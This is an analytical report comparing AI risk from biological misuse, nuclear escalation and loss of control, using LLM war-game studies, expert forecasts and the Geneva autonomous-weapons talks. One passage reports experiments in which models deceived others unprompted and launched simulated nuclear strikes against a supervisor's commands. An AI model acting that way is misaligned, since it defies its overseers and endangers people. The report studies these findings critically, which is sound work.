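Two later studies show how much the rate of nuclear use depends on the experiment's design. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make the last move of a simulated crisis in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

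GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs, even when its side was already certain to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of them, but never when Touchent gave it the same instructions in Japanese. Telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. When it reasoned in Japanese with the same English instructions, the rate was 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so using Japanese does not reliably prevent launches.

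For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, then ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

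All eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their escalation answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's, Touchent's and this study:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power over many turns, where escalation gained territory | 64% of its games |
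| Touchent | Make one final move against an enemy that could not retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five recommendations, with no game to win | Under 2% of answers |

The same model can therefore appear almost certain to launch or almost certain not to, depending on the study. The lowest figure comes from the study that offered no prize for winning. It is probably the best guide to how a model would answer a policy question, but it may not predict well how an AI agent would act under orders to win a war.

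The average was low, but the models' answers were often inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Threats or use of nuclear weapons made up 31 percent of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies.

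The researchers also checked whether the fixed list of options had forced the models into choices they would not otherwise have made. When "None of the above" was added to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. Across all topics, only one of the alternatives the models proposed included a nuclear element. The study had no human comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent or more restrained.

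### Simulated crises and real commanders

The rates of nuclear use in these experiments do not carry over to real crises, because the models produced text under invented rules with no commander to reject it. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve.

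The inconsistency is more likely to carry over to real use. An officer who asks a model for advice in an emergency may see only one answer and not know that a second attempt would have produced a different one. Testing a model in only one language or without time pressure could also give false reassurance. These findings are a good reason to test a military advice system in the exact form people will use. They do not show that the system would make war more likely than the advice leaders get now.

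That depends on what people do with the advice. A cautious leader might ignore a model that recommends a nuclear threat, while a tired or hurried one might accept the recommendation, much as the Israeli officers reportedly accepted names after spending 20 seconds on each. An experiment could give real officers different AI advice in the same simulated crisis and compare their decisions. None of the studies above did this. The human teams in Lamparth and colleagues' study played separately from the models and never received their recommendations.

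Simulations can also test whether models obey commands, which is closer to loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes experiments in which models deceived others without being told to and launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not prevent either behavior. Such disobedience is worrying in any system with access to weapons, but it is not yet loss of control, because a real supervisor could cut off the system's access or switch it off.

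### Why the results cannot rank the risks

Each kind of experiment produces a number that means something different:

| Risk | What researchers measure | What they would still need to estimate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | How many times more often people succeed with AI | Number of attempts, success rate without AI, deaths per attack |
| Escalation | Share of answers, actions or games with nuclear use | Number of crises, influence on leaders, what they would have done without AI, deaths per war |
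| Loss of control | Share of runs in which a model disobeys or deceives | Behaviour outside tests, chance that people fail to stop it, harm that follows |

Comparing a success ratio of 1.42 with a 2 percent rate of nuclear recommendations would require converting both into expected deaths, and most of the numbers needed for that do not come from experiments.

In the earlier invented example, successful attacks each kill 2,000 people, and the expected toll without AI is 20 deaths a year. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 and changed nothing else, it would add 8.4 expected deaths a year, or 8,400 if each successful attack killed 2 million people.

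Suppose that a serious nuclear crisis occurs once every ten years, and leaders always consult a model that recommends a nuclear strike 2 percent of the time. If 1 in 1,000 of those recommendations leads to a strike that leaders would not otherwise have ordered, and the resulting war kills 1 billion people, the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. If 1 in 10 does, the model adds 200,000. This estimate ignores any wars that good advice from the model might prevent.

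The same experimental results are therefore consistent with a risk from biological misuse that is far below the risk from escalation or about four times as high. Which risk is larger depends on how deadly an attack would be and how much leaders trust the model, and none of these experiments measured either.

Loss of control is even harder to convert into an estimate of deaths. If a model disobeyed in 1 percent of simulated runs, that could mean no deaths in practice, because operators would notice and switch it off. The same rate could also be an early sign of behaviour that a more capable system would hide.

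## Expert surveys and forecasts that compare the risks

Experiments cannot show how many people will attempt a biological attack, or how often leaders will follow a model's advice in a crisis, so researchers ask experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the probabilities. Several panels have given estimates for more than one AI risk, and which risk ranks highest depends heavily on how large a disaster the question describes.

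### The 2026 Delphi study

The broadest comparison is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on three rounds held between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

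The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm of similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. They gave one set of estimates for a future in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and another for a future in which they make cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations").

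| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

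(The brackets give 95 percent intervals for the experts' average. Misalignment here means AI systems acting against human goals or values.)

The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is about 4 points higher than the 17 percent for misalignment, but its interval easily includes 17 percent. The two estimates also came from different groups among the 272 experts. 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment, and people who study a danger may rate it higher than others would.

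In one question, Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose, from all 24 risks, the three that worried them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, named by 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 percent and dangerous capabilities at 21.6 percent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent. Weapons and cyberattacks got about twice that share, though nearly three quarters of the experts did not choose them.

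Mitigations lowered the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points and the one for misalignment by 8. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating these similar drops as evidence that the two risks are about equally easy to reduce. They did not ask about any particular measure, so each expert could imagine a different set of mitigations, and high estimates have further to fall.

### Problems with the categories and the threshold

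The weapons category combines autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and malware. Experts who fear an engineered pandemic and those who fear a wave of ransomware both contribute to the same 21 percent, so that figure cannot be used to compare the risks from autonomous and biological weapons.

The category also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, which Saeri and colleagues define to include weapons development, hacking, deception and self-replication by AI systems. The harm can come from malicious people, misaligned systems or a malfunction. The highest-rated risk in the study therefore combines malicious use and loss of control, and its rating does not favor either side of the debate. In their comments, the experts did not always keep the categories separate. One cited drone casualties in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities. Another, writing about misalignment, imagined an AI system that runs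 laboratory experiments and creates a deadly virus while trying to solve a human problem.

The money threshold causes more problems. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than the "$20b per year catastrophic economic impact level". The study's threshold was $100 billion, so this expert apparently spread it over five years and added up the losses from many separate attacks. On that reading, a catastrophe is almost certain even if nobody dies. Since the average estimate was only 21 percent, most of the other experts must have read the question differently or attributed much less of the damage to AI.

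Another expert pointed out that if 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's pay, the loss would also reach $100 billion, even if most people were flourishing. The experts still gave environmental harm a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. They probably did not think data centres were as likely as weapons to kill a million people by 2030.

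The 21 percent is therefore an upper limit on these experts' average probability of a million deaths from weapons and cyberattacks, and their estimate for deaths alone could be much lower.

It is also an average, so a pessimistic minority can raise it a lot. To use invented numbers, if 63 of the 84 experts had said 8 percent and the other 21 had said 60 percent, the average would be 21 percent, although the typical expert would have said 8. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than other experts do.

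### When the threshold is a tenth of humanity

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a much higher threshold, counting an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions.

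According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The medians for individual risks by 2100 were:

| Risk | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
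|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

(Specialists are the experts on the risk in question.)

Of AI, nuclear war and pathogens, superforecasters considered nuclear war the most likely to kill a tenth of humanity and AI the most likely to kill everyone. Specialists ranked AI first on both measures, with nuclear war second for killing a tenth of humanity and third for killing everyone. The specialists' figures for pathogens are weak evidence, however. The organisers worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about pathogens in separate surveys instead of the main tournament. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. When Williams pooled all the experts, biological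 risk came last on both measures.

Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thinks a catastrophe is to go on to kill nearly everyone. For superforecasters, this is about 1 in 6 for AI, 1 in 54 for nuclear war and 1 in 80 for engineered pathogens. The biorisk experts' medians imply about 1 in 3 for pathogens. The two groups' median probabilities differ by a factor of about four for an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but by a factor of 100 for one that causes extinction. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether such a pandemic would go on to kill nearly everyone.

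When the risks are ranked by expected deaths among living people instead of the chance of extinction, the order of AI and nuclear war depends on how many people a typical catastrophe short of extinction would kill. The superforecasters' medians don't include that number. If every such catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of today's 8.2 billion people, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, the medians would imply about 45 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and about 38 million from nuclear war. If each killed a fifth, the figures would be about 60 million for AI and 70 million for nuclear war.

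The tournament's probabilities are far lower than the Delphi study's. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap may come from the studies' different thresholds for a catastrophe. On the curve that Clauset fitted to wars, an event 800 times as large is about 35 times as rare. If AI disasters followed the same curve, a 21 percent chance of 1 million deaths would correspond to a 0.6 percent chance of 800 million. Nobody knows whether AI disasters follow that curve, and the Delphi figure also includes financial losses, but the two panels disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

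None of the three risks in the table is specific to autonomous weapons. If such weapons started a nuclear war, forecasters could have counted the deaths under nuclear war, AI or both.

### Newer forecasts of AI harm

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results, which cover two very different sizes of disaster.

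The smaller event is an AI-driven one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The death threshold is close to the one in California's law. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Military AI therefore ranks fairly high among the likely causes, between two forms of malicious use.

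Experts and superforecasters gave such an event at most a one in four chance by 2031. The Delphi experts had given almost as high a probability to weapons and cyberattacks alone causing either a million deaths or the same amount of damage by late 2030. It would be strange for a far deadlier event from one category to be about as likely as a smaller event from any AI cause. The Delphi experts may have been more pessimistic, or some of them may have added up many small losses, whereas the newer question asked about a single event. Small losses could add up to a large total. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. If losses rise steadily between those years, the reported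 total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $170 billion in the United States alone, though AI would account for only part of it.

The larger disaster is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years because of AI. The institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

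| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. Someone choosing between AI and other global risks would therefore want to know early on how fast AI is likely to improve.

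These shares do not measure loss of control. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so they might count a pandemic or a war in which AI played some part. Those who gave it a small share treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what might happen and still give AI very different shares.

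Combining the slow and rapid forecasts into one overall probability would also require the probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report mistakenly presented panellists' predictions of what other panellists would later say as direct probabilities of each scenario. Readers pointed out the error in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the report.

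Both new figures for 2100 are below the 12 percent that AI specialists gave in 2022, despite major progress in AI since then. This is probably because the tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk. Williams expected such people to be more worried than others in their field.

### Forecasts of epidemics caused by people

A pandemic could kill far less than a tenth of humanity and still be one of the worst disasters in modern history. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

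| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus in a laboratory | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. The bottom row covers a scenario in which companies make their models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law requires suppliers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89 percent.

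Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The 1.5 percent a year that the experts forecast if AI reached this level may not be their real estimate now, because their mistake about timing also casts doubt on what they thought the test meant. In the later laboratory trial, novices with access to models that scored well on the test completed no more of the core work than those without AI. If the experts had known that a model could pass the test and still help novices so little, they might have given a lower figure. Their forecast may also reflect more than the effect of passing the test, because a world in which AI passes it early is probably one in which other AI abilities have improved too.

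A separate model, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives similar probabilities for attackers who act alone. It combines historical cases with expert estimates. In this model, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a complex virus by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If each epidemic instead killed 100,000 people, the threshold the institute used, the same rise in probability would add only 850 expected deaths a year. Very large epidemics therefore account for most of the expected harm, as very large wars do for expected deaths in war.

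The tournament's biorisk experts may have thought inconsistently about large and small attacks. They expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. Yet their median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters' median. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of causes that the other questions missed, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose. If so, part of the experts' apparent concern about malicious use is concern about loss of control.

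### Surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys cover people who build AI systems, most of whom do not specialise in risk. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

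Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents about the same outcomes, but only where they resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10 percent. Extinction from one AI cause cannot be more likely than extinction from any AI cause, so the higher answer probably comes from the wording. Naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to picture. This is a serious problem for any ranking of risks because some descriptions on a questionnaire will always be more vivid than others.

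The researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 73 percent did so for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Like the Delphi experts, they worried a great deal about malicious use. However, these ratings do not separate how likely the researchers thought a scenario was from how bad they thought it would be.

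### Whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms

Critics of work on AI extinction risk often say that it distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

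People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. Participants were more concerned about present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited money and time. A foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both alignment research and a campaign against autonomous weapons, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings. The experiments also measured short-term reactions to headlines, and the present harms they listed had more to do with everyday life than with war.

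### How far these probabilities can support a ranking

Estimates often differ more between panels than between risks. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI specialists put the probability of an AI catastrophe at nearly six times the superforecasters' estimate. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the panels' estimates differ by a factor of 100. A funder who used the superforecasters' estimate for one risk and the specialists' for another could rank the risks in almost any order.

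Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much, even though they had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Forecasters also disagreed within each group, which the medians do not show. Some gave extinction a probability of exactly zero, which, taken literally, means that no evidence could change their minds. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, 7 of 163 forecasters did so for AI and 10 of 161 for nuclear war.

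Track records do not settle whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions that could be scored by mid-2025. People usually prefer superforecasters for their accuracy, so this result weakens the case for simply adopting their lower estimates. It does little to support the experts' higher ones, because skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to events that have never happened.

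Biological attacks lack the incident records available for cyberattacks. To improve estimates for biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues recommend panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence. They also recommend training that helps participants match their stated probabilities to how often events occur.

Loss of control is also hard to forecast because people may not have thought of the most important scenarios. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It makes little sense to assign a probability to an event that no one can describe. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something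 similar for terrorism, because a federal programme requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. The proposed method could make the list of AI risks more complete. It might also lower some estimates, since a vague fear can seem less likely once someone has to spell out every step. But the underwriters would still be guessing about events without precedent.

Asking AI models instead of people would not avoid the difficulty. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed using language models to stand in for experts, and some found it promising that the models' estimates can closely match those of real experts. But when real experts disagree by a factor of 100, a model's agreement with one group of them does not show that its estimate is right.

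The forecasts are still useful for rejecting extreme positions, though a gap of 4 percentage points between weapons and misalignment deserves almost no weight. No panel treated malicious use as negligible compared with loss of control, and the superforecasters' medians for nuclear war make it hard to dismiss a danger just because it would probably leave survivors. The repeated finding that AI looks worse relative to nuclear war at the extinction threshold also deserves some weight, because the superforecasters and the specialists agree on it even though their estimates are very different.

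For a funder, the most useful of these forecasts is the one about safeguards against epidemics, because it estimates how much a specific set of measures would reduce a specific risk. Williams recommends asking more questions of this kind. None of these panels estimated how much a treaty on autonomous weapons would lower the chance of war, or how much a given amount of alignment research would lower the chance of losing control of AI.

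## What attempts to reduce each risk have achieved

People have worked for years on all three risks, and their results so far are the best available guide to how tractable each risk is. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has achieved the least for the time spent on it. Safeguards against malicious use have the clearest measured results, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, limit how long those results last.

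### The Geneva talks before November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The talks began in 2013, after a report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings. Diplomats held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to the UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems). The group's sessions in the timeline add up to 62 days between 2017 and 2023, or about nine a year.

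Those 62 days produced little that restricts anyone. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. In 2021 the experts met for 20 days, longer than in any other year, but adopted no substantive report. In 2023 they converged on the view that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which mostly restates existing law. Russia had slowed the work early on. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it insisted on cutting the 2019 session from ten days to seven.

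From November 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised during the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions up to September 2025. A year later, all 128 countries accepted a text that defines these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

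They accepted it only after heavy cuts. American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards on the last day, including a requirement that people review the targets an AI system selects, according to a Washington Post report carried by IANS in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the diplomats removed requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations could not keep up with the edits.

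### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met again in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one. The seven countries wanted to finish the treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

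Most governments were on their side, though the number of supporters depends on what is counted. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto and resolutions are not binding, 163 states backed a resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The same campaign told Newsweek that 130 countries support a binding instrument and more than 70 are ready to negotiate. Halfway through the conference it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to Jurist, a legal news service, that figure includes states that were only "open to" negotiating. The campaign counts about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

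The United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a US working paper that proposed five more years of work on voluntary rules instead. The United States argued that states could adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. That argument is strongest for systems like missile defences and weakest for weapons that target people, which may not recognise a surrender. The US preference for voluntary rules was also less convincing because American diplomats had just helped to weaken a voluntary text.

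Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons and also raised procedural objections. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, so the delegates had to meet informally all week (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording of the proposal through the last days:

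| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
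| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rely on delegates' descriptions of closed meetings. But other reports describe the same result. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

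The Swiss view has only a little merit. In 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Five years later, the parties have replaced "possible measures" with "an instrument".

A large majority ended up with so little because decisions required consensus. Each concession was meant to win over Russia and the United States, but neither had any reason to stop asking for more, since a failed conference would have left them as free as before. A majority vote would have produced a stronger text, but the two countries could then have declined to sign it. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to choose between weak rules that might cover the main military powers and strong rules that probably would not. Rauf expects the states most committed to a treaty to consider leaving the CCW if there is no progress in the next two years.

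### What made earlier weapons treaties possible

States have banned weapons before, in and out of the CCW:

| Agreement | How states reached it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Talks in Geneva, after the United States had given up its own programme | Nearly every state joined, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Consensus in the CCW | The major military powers accepted it |
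| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Talks among willing states outside the CCW | Members destroyed more than 55 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined |

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them when the country already had nuclear ones. That made the Biological Weapons Convention easy for the United States to accept. The convention did establish that no government openly defends having such weapons. But it has no inspection system, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union from secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

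The ban on blinding lasers shows that consensus can work. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, which armies had not yet come to depend on. They kept the lasers they cared about, such as those for measuring range and guiding bombs. The CCW has had few successes since. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although a 2003 protocol covers clearing explosives after a war.

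In 1996, the CCW's parties agreed to restrict landmines but not ban them, although the mines were already killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and 14 months later more than 120 had signed it. The United States never joined but largely stopped using the mines, which suggests that a treaty can influence countries outside it. But the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

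Autonomous weapons lack most of the features that helped these agreements. Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, and armies expect autonomy to make them even more useful because jamming could no longer stop them. Inspectors also cannot see whether a weapon is autonomous, since a software update could turn a drone that waits for a pilot's approval into one that does not.

The best prospect is probably a narrow ban like the one on blinding lasers. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control. Armies could keep their missile defences under the first prohibition, but they may value anti-personnel drones far more than they valued blinding lasers.

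### A ban or confidence-building measures

Some analysts favor confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to avoid misreading each other. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for close encounters between their warships and aircraft without having to give up any ships. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles, along with shared testing standards and a commitment to keep people in control of nuclear launches.

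These measures suit the danger of accidental war much better than a ban on anti-personnel weapons does. They require cooperation only from the few countries whose machines might encounter each other, and complying is in each country's interest because none wants a software error to start a war. The one relevant success came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country offered a way to verify this, and few experts thought either had planned to give AI that control, so the agreement may have changed very little.

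Voluntary measures can also fail when countries need them most. The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime safety in 1998, yet a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001 and the two governments spent 11 days arguing over the crew. Voluntary rules are also not always easier to agree on than binding ones. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration on military AI, and the United States and China did not sign.

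The case for a ban rests on the danger of massacres. Rules for encounters between navies would not protect a minority from drones sent by its own government, or a city from a militia that gets its weapons from a friendly state. A treaty could make manufacturers and exporters more reluctant to supply such weapons, even if some countries stayed out. People who mainly fear escalation to nuclear war should therefore prefer confidence-building measures, while those who mainly fear massacres have better reason to campaign for a ban. Governments can pursue both, though spending two years negotiating an instrument in Geneva would leave diplomats less time for other work.

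### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also refuse to let militaries use their models in certain ways. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is the most serious test of such a refusal so far.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. When the company refused to accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for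 suppliers that could endanger military systems.

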